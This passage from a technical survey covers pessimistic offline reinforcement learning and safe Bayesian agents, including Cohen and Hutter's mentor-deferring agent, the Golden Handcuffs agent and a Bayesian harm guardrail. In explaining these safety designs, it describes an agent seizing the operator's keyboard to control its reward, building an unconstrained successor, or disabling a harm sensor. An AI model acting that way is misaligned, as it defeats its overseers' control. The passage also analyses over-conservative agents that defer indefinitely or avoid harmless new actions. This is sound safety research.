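In the example, B's share of the data is 10 out of 1,010, or about 1 per cent. If the policy always takes B, B's value falls by 100α and A's rises by α, so B stays ahead only if α is below about 0.002. With a larger α, the two values are equal when the policy mixes the actions, taking B about 3 per cent of the time at α = 0.1 and 1.2 per cent at α = 1. As α grows, the policy more closely copies the people or program that collected the data.

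This correction depends on each action's share of the dataset, not on the number of trials. Suppose the dataset grew to 100,000 trials of A and 1,000 of B, with the same averages. The lower confidence bounds would clearly favour B, even at the full penalty. But conservative Q-learning with the same α would mix the actions in the same proportions as before, so a designer has to reduce α as the data grow.

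Kim and Oh report that the performance of conservative Q-learning is highly sensitive to the penalty weight α. Their variant replaces the one-step target with an average of returns over several steps of the recorded trajectories, so it estimates the value of a mixture of the learned policy and the policy that collected the data. Because this mixture stays closer to the recorded behaviour, a mild penalty is enough, and Kim and Oh report good results over a wide range of α. They also prove that the mixture performs at least as well as the data-collecting policy. The drawback is a bias towards the data-collecting policy, which does the most harm when that policy is poor.

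Other learners add a direct penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, often the logarithm of π(a|s)/π_D(a|s). This restrains the learner only weakly, since making an action a thousand times more likely adds just 6.9 to the penalty, and a million times more likely adds 13.8. Small departures also compound. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps makes the whole sequence nearly 14,000 times more likely. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* cites work on language models trained from human feedback which found that such penalties alone don't keep a model within the range of its data.

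### What the data have to cover

The general guarantee uses a coverage coefficient:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

The numerator is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that policy π spends on a state–action pair. The denominator is that pair's share of the dataset. In the example, C is 1.01 for always taking A and 101 for always taking B. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives the following bound for a pessimistic learner, up to a constant factor:

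$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The dataset holds n transitions, V_max is the largest possible value, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. The learner competes with any policy π that the data cover well, whether or not π is optimal. To keep the same bound, n must grow in proportion to C_π, so competing with "always B" takes 100 times as much data as competing with "always A".

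Without pessimism, the bound contains the largest coefficient of any candidate policy. If a task consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions and every sequence of answers leads to a different state, there are over a million paths, and some policy has a coefficient of at least a million whatever the dataset contains. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives Go as an example where covering every policy would take an enormous amount of data, because almost every position is reachable under some policy.

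A learner can't subtract this bound from each policy's estimated value, because C_π depends on which states the policy would reach in an unknown environment. The method behind the guarantee keeps every candidate value function that fits the data about as well as the true one should. It then scores each policy by the lowest remaining estimate of its value and picks the policy with the highest score.

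The candidates must suit the problem even when the data have good coverage. Che lists a case in which the data cover every policy and the candidates include every policy's exact value function. No algorithm can solve all such tasks with a reasonable amount of data if the dataset consists of separate transitions, but an algorithm can if the dataset contains whole trajectories. Designers should therefore store complete trajectories even if their current method uses only single steps.

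### Which uncertainty set a penalty implies

Many of these penalties amount to planning for the worst model in some uncertainty set. For the choice between A and B, the set contains every combination of means within the margins, and picking the action with the higher lower confidence bound is exactly the max-min solution. In longer tasks, the worst model in an L1 ball of radius ψ lowers an action's value by at most γψ/2 times the range of next-state values, and this bound can be subtracted as a penalty. Because the penalty applies to each state and action separately, the implied set is rectangular and can contain false worst cases such as the drone's two opposite winds.

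When updating a Q-value, some learners consider only next actions that appear in the dataset. Ni and colleagues proved that this corresponds to an uncertainty set in which every unseen action leads to a dead end with the lowest possible reward forever. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the learner values such an action at −100. For recorded actions, the set contains only the estimated model, so the learner has no protection against overvaluing an action that was tried once with a lucky result.

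A penalty with an adjustable coefficient corresponds to a set without a sharp edge. Nature can choose any model but pays a price κ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. Ni and colleagues show that the worst-case value of the next state is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \frac{1}{2\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}[V(s')]$$

For example, if the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, the mean is 5 and the variance is 25. At κ = 25 the worst-case value is about 4.5. Halving κ doubles the penalty and lowers the value to about 4.

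The correspondence is inexact in practice. The variance in the formula comes from chance events within one model, so it would remain even if the agent knew that model perfectly. Learning algorithms usually replace this variance with the disagreement among several trained models, which is a better measure of ignorance but doesn't follow from the derivation.

### When the penalty costs too much

In Ni and colleagues' slot-machine experiment, a large penalty kept the agent on the only arm in its dataset. The trained models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unseen arm as about the familiar one. The penalty is this disagreement multiplied by a coefficient λ, so the agent pulls the familiar arm once λ is large enough that the extra penalty on the unseen arm exceeds any advantage in that arm's predicted payout.

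Ni and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why averaging over models helps. It divides a model's squared error in the situations a policy reaches by its squared error on the data. The robust version uses the largest ratio of any model in the set, while the Bayesian version averages both errors over the posterior before dividing. Suppose one model has a posterior probability of 99 per cent and a squared error of 0.01 everywhere. Another has a probability of 1 per cent, no error on the data, and a squared error of 1 in the situations the policy reaches. The robust ratio is infinite, while the Bayesian ratio is about 2.

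The theorem states that for some dataset the Bayesian policy beats the max-min policy by more than an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{C_{\text{robust}}(\text{max-min})} - \sqrt{\max\left(C_{\text{Bayes}}(\text{ideal}),\ C_{\text{Bayes}}(\text{Bayesian})\right)}$$

where the brackets name the policy. The result proves only that such a dataset exists, and its proof seems to have a gap. The proof uses two models that disagree about only one of two arms, and the max-min policy always pulls the other arm. By the definition above, that policy's robust ratio is zero, so the formula promises no advantage. The Bayesian agent can still do better in this example by testing the disputed arm, but the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

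Ni and colleagues' full algorithm, NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian"), trains 100 neural-network models on the dataset as an approximate posterior. It then trains a policy to maximise the average return over these models, with no penalty for uncertainty. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during an episode which models fit its observations.

NEUBAY has no penalty, so it guards against inflated values by rolling out long imagined trajectories. Its estimate then consists mostly of predicted rewards and depends less on the value assigned to the final state. With γ = 0.99, that final value has a weight of 95 per cent after five steps but 13 per cent after 200. Model errors build up over a trajectory, so NEUBAY stops it when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. In most tasks, a quarter of the trajectories lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

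Stopping earlier worked badly, even though it seems more careful. When Ni and colleagues set the limit at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. With shorter trajectories, the results depended more on the value estimates at the end, which were far too high.

The main experiments covered 33 datasets from simulated robots. Ni and colleagues grouped them by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by coverage:

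| Type of dataset | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY set new best average scores on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But in each of the four benchmark suites, the best pessimistic method that used a learned model had a higher average. The averages were 83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1 on the 12 walking and running tasks, 73.3 against 64.7 on nine similar tasks with narrower data, 28.1 against 21.1 on object manipulation, and 64.9 against 28.8 on mazes. Pessimism is therefore still the better default for narrow data. The case for dropping it is strongest when the recorded behaviour was poor or moderately varied.

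Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and varied its coefficient λ. The table gives average scores, and the last two rows exclude tasks where the method scored zero.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Object manipulation (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
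| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

In the first row, any coefficient up to 0.2 gives almost the same result, while in the mazes even the smallest penalty removes most of the score. Results also vary widely between the datasets behind each average. A penalty raised the score of a simulated one-legged robot from 54.2 to 105.8 on medium-quality data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on data from random behaviour. It also raised the score on a pen-turning task from 20.8 to 35.9, but each of these gains needed a different coefficient. Heavy penalties significantly reduced performance on six of eight low-quality datasets.

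The comparison favours λ = 0 because Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's other settings without a penalty and kept them when they added one. The scores also measure average return in simulations, where falling over does no lasting damage. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing the penalty back for safety-critical uses.

### Tuning the coefficient without live trials

Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment. This is common in benchmarks, but a hospital can't try out twenty treatment policies to find the best penalty.

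For single-step decisions, the designer can hold back part of the data to compare penalty coefficients. For the policy trained with each coefficient, the designer multiplies each held-back reward by the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The average of these weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, provided the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. Each estimate should come with a margin of error.

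The method multiplies the weights across steps, so it becomes unreliable over long runs. If the old policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, only about one recorded run in a million matches any given deterministic policy. The designer could instead train a second learner to evaluate the policies, but that learner also has settings to tune.

Choosing between just two candidate value functions is difficult, even if one of them is exactly right. The obvious test measures how far each Q-value is from the observed reward plus the discounted next value. This gap includes noise from random next states, and the amount of noise depends on the candidate. A wrong function that gives every state nearly the same value can therefore score better than the right one.

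*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes BVFT, a method that avoids this problem. It groups state–action pairs together when each of the two candidates gives them roughly the same value, then tests which candidate satisfies the Bellman equation of the grouped problem. If values run from 0 to 10 and the designer rounds them to steps of 0.5, there are about 400 groups, however many states the task has. With more than two candidates, BVFT uses a tournament of these pairwise comparisons. The method requires one candidate to be nearly right and data that cover the grouped problem well.

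Another option is to test the coefficient on simulated versions of the problem. Ni and colleagues suggest validating policies under the learned posterior, which a designer could do as follows:

1. Draw a model from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one, collected by the same policy.
3. Run the learner on this dataset with each coefficient.
4. Compute the value of each resulting policy under the model from step 1.
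5. Repeat for many models, and choose the coefficient with the highest average value among those that keep serious losses rare enough.

For a choice as simple as A or B, the designer can skip the simulation and calculate the risk directly. Under the earlier assumption about B's success rate, taking B gains 0.167 per trial on average, and there is about a 3 per cent chance that B is more than 0.1 worse than A. If that risk is acceptable, the designer should set c below 0.52. The designer should also check the result under a few harsh models, as in a sweep over set sizes.

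Two signs of a badly set penalty can be checked without test data. If an estimated value exceeds the largest possible return, the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, the learner is overestimating. If the learned policy matches the old one in almost every state, this suggests that the penalty is too strong, unless the old policy was already close to the best.

Sometimes no coefficient is adequate because the dataset contains too little information about the actions that matter. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy. If coverage is poor, the designer should report a range for the policy's value instead of a single figure, and delay deployment until more data are available.

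## Setting the pessimism of a Bayesian agent that meets new kinds of event

The penalties used in offline learning work poorly for a new kind of event, because the data contain no examples of it and the trained models may all be wrong about it in the same way. The designer can't forbid the event either, because writing a rule against it requires describing it first.

Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic Bayesian agent for meeting new kinds of event. It plans against models in which a new event ends all reward, so it tends to avoid the event even if nobody has described it.

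### How the agent decides

The agent begins with two lists of hypotheses, which can be infinite. One contains world-models, and the other contains mentor-models, each of which describes how the mentor chooses actions. Cohen and Hutter assume that each list contains the truth. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies every discounted return by 1 − γ so that values also lie between 0 and 1. At each step it does the following:

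1. Form the credible set, the most probable world-models whose total probability exceeds the threshold β.
2. Find the policy with the best worst case over this set. Call its worst-case value Y.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their posterior probabilities. Let X be the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
4. Draw a random positive number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
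5. Defer to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0. Otherwise, act on the policy from step 2.

Suppose X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5. The agent defers if Z is below 0.3, which happens 15 per cent of the time. If Y rises to 0.78, the agent defers only if Z is below 0.02, which happens 1 per cent of the time. The random draws let the agent keep testing any hypothesis under which the mentor does much better than it does, and how often it tests one depends on that hypothesis's probability. Because Z is always positive, the agent gradually stops deferring once the mentor has no advantage.

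When Y is 0, every policy earns nothing from then on under at least one model in the credible set. The max-min objective can no longer rank the actions, so the agent always defers.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens when someone takes an action that completes one of those histories. Examples include pressing a certain button and, from the post that introduced the work, taking an action after which everyone is probably about to die.

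The proof uses an imaginary variant of the true model μ. For an event E that has never happened, the variant μ_E makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent's list of models has to contain μ_E, so Cohen and Hutter include every model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. If the limit is polynomial time, for example, the list contains μ_E for every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time, and nobody has to write those events down.

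Let w be the prior probability of μ, and c the prior probability of μ_E divided by w. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their probabilities at c.
2. The models outside the credible set have a total probability below 1 − β. If μ_E has a probability above 1 − β, it must therefore be inside.
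3. With μ_E in the set, any plan that starts by triggering E has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers.
4. The agent can therefore be the first to trigger E only if the probability of μ_E falls to 1 − β or lower, which means that the probability of μ falls to (1 − β)/c or lower.
5. The chance that the probability of the true model ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

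The last step uses a standard result about fair games. The reciprocal of the true model's probability behaves like the price of a fairly priced share, which on average does not rise. If its price reached k times the purchase price more than one time in k, an investor could make an expected profit by buying it and selling at that point. Setting k to cw/(1 − β) gives

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

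The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, so if the mentor would never cause E, then E probably never happens. This holds even if the mentor avoids E without recognising the danger.

However, the guarantee covers only who takes the final action, and some events build up over many actions. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. They prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices favour heads. E would probably never happen with the mentor alone, but it is certain to happen eventually with the agent. If β is high enough, the agent almost certainly leaves the final step to the mentor, who takes it by an ordinary coin toss after the agent's choices have brought E within reach.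 A mentor who would never cause a catastrophe alone might complete one in the same way.

### How close β must be to 1

To limit the chance of failure to δ, the designer needs

$$1-\beta \;\le\; \delta\, c\, w$$

Many priors over programs halve a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. With such a prior, c = 2⁻²⁰ means describing the event takes about 20 more bits than describing the true model alone. If w is 2⁻³⁰ and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure, 1 − β can be at most about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸. A computer that stores β in double precision would round it to 1.

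This requirement can be looser if, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, the mentor chooses the first N actions and the agent then treats its posterior as a new prior. If this raises w to 1/2, then 1 − β can be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁹. The value of c stays the same unless the mentor triggers E, because μ and μ_E predict the same data until then.

Values of β that seem cautious fall far short of either figure. At β = 0.99, the bound on the chance of failure is about 10¹³ when w is 2⁻³⁰ and about 21,000 when w is 1/2. No probability can exceed 1, so neither bound guarantees anything. The prior weight of a realistic environment would also be far smaller than 2⁻³⁰, since a program that describes one would need far more than 30 bits.

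When models make different predictions about what the agent observes, the agent can exclude a wrong model with fairly little data, even at an extreme β. Suppose the agent has noticed a useful pattern and starts with even odds that it is real or a coincidence. If each confirming observation is certain under the pattern and has a 50 per cent chance under coincidence, it takes seven observations to exclude coincidence from the credible set at β = 0.99, and 57 when 1 − β is 9 × 10⁻¹⁸. The number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − β), so the difference might matter little in a data-rich task.

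Data in which E never occurs cannot exclude μ_E, because μ_E differs from the true model only in what follows E. The lasting over-conservatism caused by a high β therefore comes from untested events. For the smaller of these two values of 1 − β, the credible set contains every model with a probability of at least about one in 10¹⁷, including models in which a new event that is actually harmless ends all reward.

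### Does the agent defer forever?

The three-model agent at the start could wait forever because it learned nothing by waiting. An agent that defers, however, learns from the results of the mentor's actions. If a model predicts disaster after something the mentor does routinely, the next ordinary reward after that action refutes the model.

Cohen and Hutter prove that for any fixed β the probability of deferral tends to 0, and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. The main step is to show that, for all models in the credible set, predictions about the consequences of the agent's actual behavior converge to the truth. The worst-case value Y therefore approaches the true value of the agent's policy, and the comparison with the mentor rarely leads to deferral. The variant μ_E can stay in the set forever, because its predictions are correct as long as nobody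 triggers E.

This proof requires the true rewards to stay above some positive number. Otherwise, a long run of zero rewards could leave Y at 0 and keep the agent deferring. A designer can usually meet this condition by rescaling the rewards, for example by assigning 0.1 to failure and 1 to success. If the condition is not met, the performance guarantees may fail, but the guarantee about precedent still holds.

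The proof gives no finite limit on how long deferral lasts. Consider a model that matches the true environment until step one million and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No observation before that step is evidence against it. At that step, the model assigns every policy a value of 0, so the agent defers if the model is still in the credible set. The next reward refutes the model, but another may predict that rewards end at step two million. There is such a model for every time step, and raising β lets more of them into the credible set.

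The agent may also never stop deferring, even if its probability of deferring tends to 0. If it deferred with probability 1/t at step t, it would defer about 14 times in the first million steps and would never stop. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in his March 2020 summary for the Alignment Newsletter that the agent queries its mentor finitely many times, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

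### Is a safe agent still useful?

In the February 2020 post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen questioned how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act. Cohen also thought that at a safe β the agent might never become much better than a human.

Shah questioned more broadly whether any method that works without information about what people value could be safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and also useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Pessimism is one such method, and so are impact measures, which discourage an agent from making large changes to the world. According to Shah, an agent with a safe β may end up always deferring. The limit theorem contradicts this for any fixed β over an infinite lifetime, but it sets no time limit, so the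 agent may still defer for as long as anyone is willing to run it.

In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong (2020) objected that designers have no guidance for choosing the pessimism parameter. The best value may differ between two worlds that the designer cannot tell apart, and some values could be disastrous. The formula for 1 − β partly addresses this objection by showing how β should change with the complexity of the event and of the environment, but a designer cannot calculate c or w for the real world.

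Cohen's post also argues, more hopefully, that a much lower β might prevent the most likely failures. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards. One hypothesis is that reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, and another is that it depends on which keys somebody presses. Seizing the keyboard, a form of wireheading, is the best plan under the keyboard hypothesis but earns very little under the satisfaction hypothesis.

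For example, suppose the keyboard hypothesis has a probability of 90 per cent and the satisfaction hypothesis has 10 per cent. Honest work is worth 0.8 under both, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard hypothesis and 0 under the other. An agent that maximises average value seizes the keyboard, because the average value of doing so is 0.9. A max-min agent works honestly if its credible set includes both hypotheses. The set includes both if β is at least 0.9.

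Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal, and it has a weakness. If a satisfied operator presses the wrong key, the reward matches the key pressed, not the operator's satisfaction. If the agent's satisfaction hypothesis gives such a slip a 1 per cent chance, one slip would raise the odds in favour of the keyboard hypothesis from 9 to 1 to 900 to 1. The satisfaction hypothesis would then drop out of the credible set unless β were at least 0.9989. A designer who relies on a moderate β therefore has to make sure the benign hypothesis keeps fitting the data, or include hypotheses that account for typing errors.

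In an Oxford doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023) still defended pessimism as a viable path to safe artificial agents, provided the agent can quantify its uncertainty well.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design. The agent maximises the plain average value over all its models, without a credible set or max-min. The environment only gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes models that give a reward of −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a period of normal rewards, the agent expects them to continue, so it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose.

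Before each step, the agent calculates V*, the highest average value that any policy could achieve. If V* is −1 or lower, a mentor acts for that step. Let p be the probability that the reward will be −L from now on. Since no reward exceeds 1,

$$V^* \;\le\; 1 - p\,(L+1)$$

With L = 2²⁰, or about a million, the agent hands over control once p reaches about two in a million. Unlike max-min, this rule takes probability into account. A one-in-a-billion chance of the penalty lowers the value by only about 0.001, so the agent keeps control.

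The agent also defers to a mentor at random to learn. At step t, unless a mentor is already in charge, it starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3). The period lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, and there can be several mentors to choose from. This leaves exploration to policies that the designer already trusts.

| | Cohen and Hutter's agent | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Worst model in the credible set | Imagined reward of −L, weighted by its probability |
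| Setting | β | L |
| Defers for safety | When the best worst-case value is 0 | When the best average value is −1 or lower |
| Defers to learn | When a sampled mentor looks better | At random, less and less often |
| Guarantee for a simple new event | Holds with high probability if β is close enough to 1 | Always holds if L is large enough |
| Bound on deferrals for safety | None known | L ln(1/w) / (1 − γ) on average |

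### How often the Golden Handcuffs agent defers

The bound in the last row of the table improves on the earlier agent. Ebtekar and Cohen obtain it by asking only whether rewards will stay normal in the near future. Models that predict an end to reward at some distant date suggest that an agent's confidence that rewards will stay normal forever can grow more slowly than any computable function.

The proof treats false alarms as a limited budget. Each time the agent gives some probability to an immediate penalty and the penalty does not arrive, the true model gains ground. Because the true model starts with probability w, these probabilities can add up to at most ln(1/w) on average over the agent's lifetime. With w = 2⁻⁵⁰, that is about 35. Looking further ahead multiplies the budget by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, giving about 3,466. Every deferral for safety uses up at least 1/L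 of this budget, so with L = 2²⁰ the expected number of such deferrals is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w} \;=\; 2^{20} \times 100 \times 34.7 \;\approx\; 3.6 \text{ billion steps}$$

At one decision per second, that would take 115 years. This is an upper limit, which the agent would reach only if it spread its suspicion as inefficiently as possible, with barely enough at each step to trigger a deferral. The actual number could be far smaller, but only experiments with a working approximation could show by how much.

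The limit excludes the random deferrals for learning, which can be just as costly. The schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen use in their proof gives the following figures when γ is 0.99:

| Step | Chance of starting a mentor period | Length of the period | Approximate share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| One million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
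| One trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

A human mentor could not supply this much control, so the schedule would suit a trusted program better. A designer could make the periods rarer or shorter, but then the regret theorem as proved would no longer apply.

This theorem compares the agent at each step with what the best mentor would achieve from the same point. A trap the agent has already entered therefore does not count against it, which avoids the usual obstacle to such bounds. Over the first T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls grows roughly as T^(2/3) ln T, so the average squared shortfall tends to 0. The agent comes to match or beat every mentor that it has a fixed chance of consulting, except on a share of steps that shrinks to 0.

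The constants in the theorem are very large. With a single mentor and the same values of L, γ and w, the bound is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ × T^(2/3). A squared shortfall can't exceed 1 at any step, so the total over T steps can't exceed T, and the bound gives no information until it drops below T, after about 4 × 10⁴² steps. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's performance need not remain inferior, but it does not help a designer predict performance over a realistic lifetime.

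### Which events the Golden Handcuffs agent avoids

The safety proof resembles the one for the earlier agent. The prior contains programs that simulate an ordinary environment but switch the reward to −L forever once the history meets some criterion. Observations made before the criterion is met are not evidence against such a program. Programs with shorter criteria have higher prior probability, so the agent assigns a higher probability to the penalty when a history meets a short criterion for the first time.

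Ebtekar and Cohen express the result in terms of K(E), the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether E has occurred. If

$$L \;\ge\; 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent never triggers E before a mentor does. The constant C depends on the programming language behind the prior but not on the event or on L, and Ebtekar and Cohen give no value for it. The result holds with certainty and does not depend on w, so a complex environment doesn't weaken it as it weakens the guarantee for the earlier agent.

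Covering complex events still requires a very large L. With L = 2²⁰, the guarantee covers events of at most 20 − C bits, and 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. Each additional bit doubles the required L and the limit on safety deferrals, so ten more bits raise the limit from 3.6 billion steps to 3.7 trillion. A catastrophe that took a thousand bits to describe would need an L of at least 10³⁰¹.

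A criterion can help prevent a harm without describing it. A short program could stop at the first action that differs in some simple way from all previous ones, and many catastrophes would probably involve such an action. The agent would then hand over control without needing a model of the catastrophe. How much protection this gives in practice is unknown, because the agent is not computable and nobody has tested an approximation.

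The override also applies to surprises that the agent did not cause. If an observation creates a sufficiently simple kind of novelty, V* falls to −1 or lower, and the mentor can take precautions or shut the agent down. However, Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent might already have built a successor without handcuffs, which the mentor may be unable to stop. The theorem rules this out only if the designer sets L high enough to cover building one.

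### Harmless novelty

Both proofs hold whether or not E is harmful. The earlier agent plans against a model in which E ends all reward, and the Golden Handcuffs agent plans against one in which E gives a reward of −L forever. Such models exist for the first use of a better medicine as well as for the first release of a poison. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent will avoid some benign actions, including simple kinds of achievement that require more skill than any mentor has.

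Armstrong asks what a conservative agent should do when it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The agent should leave the button alone if it starts a launch, but doing so would be disastrous if the button cancels one. An agent that respects precedent doesn't press the button in either case unless a mentor has done so. It may hand over control to the mentor, but that helps only if the mentor knows what the button does.

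The agent can still improve on the mentor somewhat. In the coin-flip example, it earns more by choosing a familiar action more often. Every long history is new in some respect, so an agent that avoided all novelty could never act. Both agents ignore a novelty if its description is long enough, and β and L set that length. But description length doesn't reliably indicate harm, so the agents can fail to avoid a harmful event with a long description and will avoid a harmless one with a short description. Raising β or L makes them avoid more events of both kinds.

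A designer can reduce the cost by having the mentor demonstrate the harmless new events that a task requires. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, one demonstration followed by a normal reward refutes the model in which the event ends all reward. The Golden Handcuffs agent may need more. Its optimising policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) \;>\; L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If the right-hand side is 1,000, the mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences. A large L therefore also increases the number of demonstrations.

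Demonstrations cannot cover anything that no mentor can do. To widen what the agent can do, Ebtekar and Cohen suggest more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. But this requires a policy that is already capable and safe, which is much of what the designer wanted from the agent.

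## Blocking single actions by their worst plausible probability of harm

An agent that is pessimistic about its whole plan may refuse an action over a small possible loss as readily as over a disaster. A designer can avoid this without changing the agent's objective by adding a separate guardrail, which estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

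In the example with models A, B and C, suppose that only the loss of 20 counts as harm. A check that includes model C blocks the bold action. The agent then picks the remaining action with the highest average value, which is the modest one. The max-min agent did not choose that action at any setting of β.

### Searching for a cautious but plausible model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies checks of this kind. Cohen also co-designed the pessimistic Bayesian agent described in the previous section. The check uses a list of models, which the paper calls theories. Each model has a posterior probability and gives its own probability that the proposed action causes harm. The designer doesn't have to write a safety rule, but must supply data that carry information about harm.

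Bengio and colleagues compare the models to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates of harm fails if the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate is always safe, but a single far-fetched model can block every action. They therefore look for a model that is reasonably probable and predicts a high probability of harm.

Suppose an agent in a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and harm means a leak. The threshold is 0.05.

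| Model | Posterior | Probability of a leak | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is sound | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| The valve is worn | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.0036 |
| The valve is cracked | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The products add up to an average leak probability of about 0.022, so a check that uses the average allows the action. A check that uses the worst model blocks it, because 0.9 is far above the threshold. If a plausibility cutoff removes the cracked-valve model, the worst remaining estimate is 0.02 and this check also allows the action. The worst-case decision depends on whether the cutoff keeps a model with a 2 per cent posterior.

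### The bound for independent data

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues propose using the model with the largest product of posterior and harm probability:

$$\tilde m = \arg\max_m\ P(m \mid D)\,h(m)$$

Here D is the data and h(m) is the probability of harm under model m. They proved that after enough observations, h(m̃) is at least as high as the true probability of harm. By then, the true model has the highest posterior. For the selected model m̃, the posterior times the harm probability is at least as large as it is for the true model. Since the posterior of m̃ is no larger, its harm probability must be at least as high.

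The proof assumes that observations come independently from the same distribution, that the models are distinct, and that the list is countable and includes the true model with a positive prior. It doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

In the example, this rule selects the cracked-valve model and blocks the action. If new evidence made a crack less likely, the estimate would stay at 0.9 until that model's posterior fell to about 0.004, then drop straight to 0.02. If the other two models gave a leak probability of exactly 0, the rule would select the cracked-valve model at any posterior above 0, so more data would unblock the action only if they ruled that model out completely.

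### The bound for dependent data

An acting agent's observations are rarely independent, because earlier results affect what it does next. For this case Bengio and colleagues rank the models from most to least probable and keep the nth model if

$$P(m_n \mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} P(m_k \mid D)$$

The check then uses the highest harm probability among the models it keeps. A smaller cutoff α keeps more models, which makes the check more cautious. The ratio of the two sides' probabilities is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18, for the worn valve and 0.02 for the cracked valve. The check blocks the action if α is at most 0.02 and allows it otherwise.

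Let w be the prior probability of the true model. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action at any step. The proof uses the same fair-game argument as Cohen and Hutter's. The true model's posterior probably never falls below δw, so the check always keeps it. The list must still contain the true model, but the models no longer have to be distinct.

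Under this guarantee, the check can drop few alarming models. If the three valve models started with equal priors of 1/3, a guarantee at 95 per cent confidence requires α below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The check then keeps the cracked-valve model and blocks the action. With a realistic list of models, w would be much smaller, and α would have to shrink with it.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that is easier to compute, the largest product divided by δw. Here it is 0.018/0.017, slightly more than 1, so it does not limit the probability.

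A small α also offers some protection against tampering, for the same reason that a high β can keep an agent from seizing the keyboard. While a harm sensor works, the check probably keeps both a model of harm itself and a model of what the sensor records. If the first model predicts that disabling the sensor would cause harm, the check can block the first attempt to disable it.

### The exploding bandit

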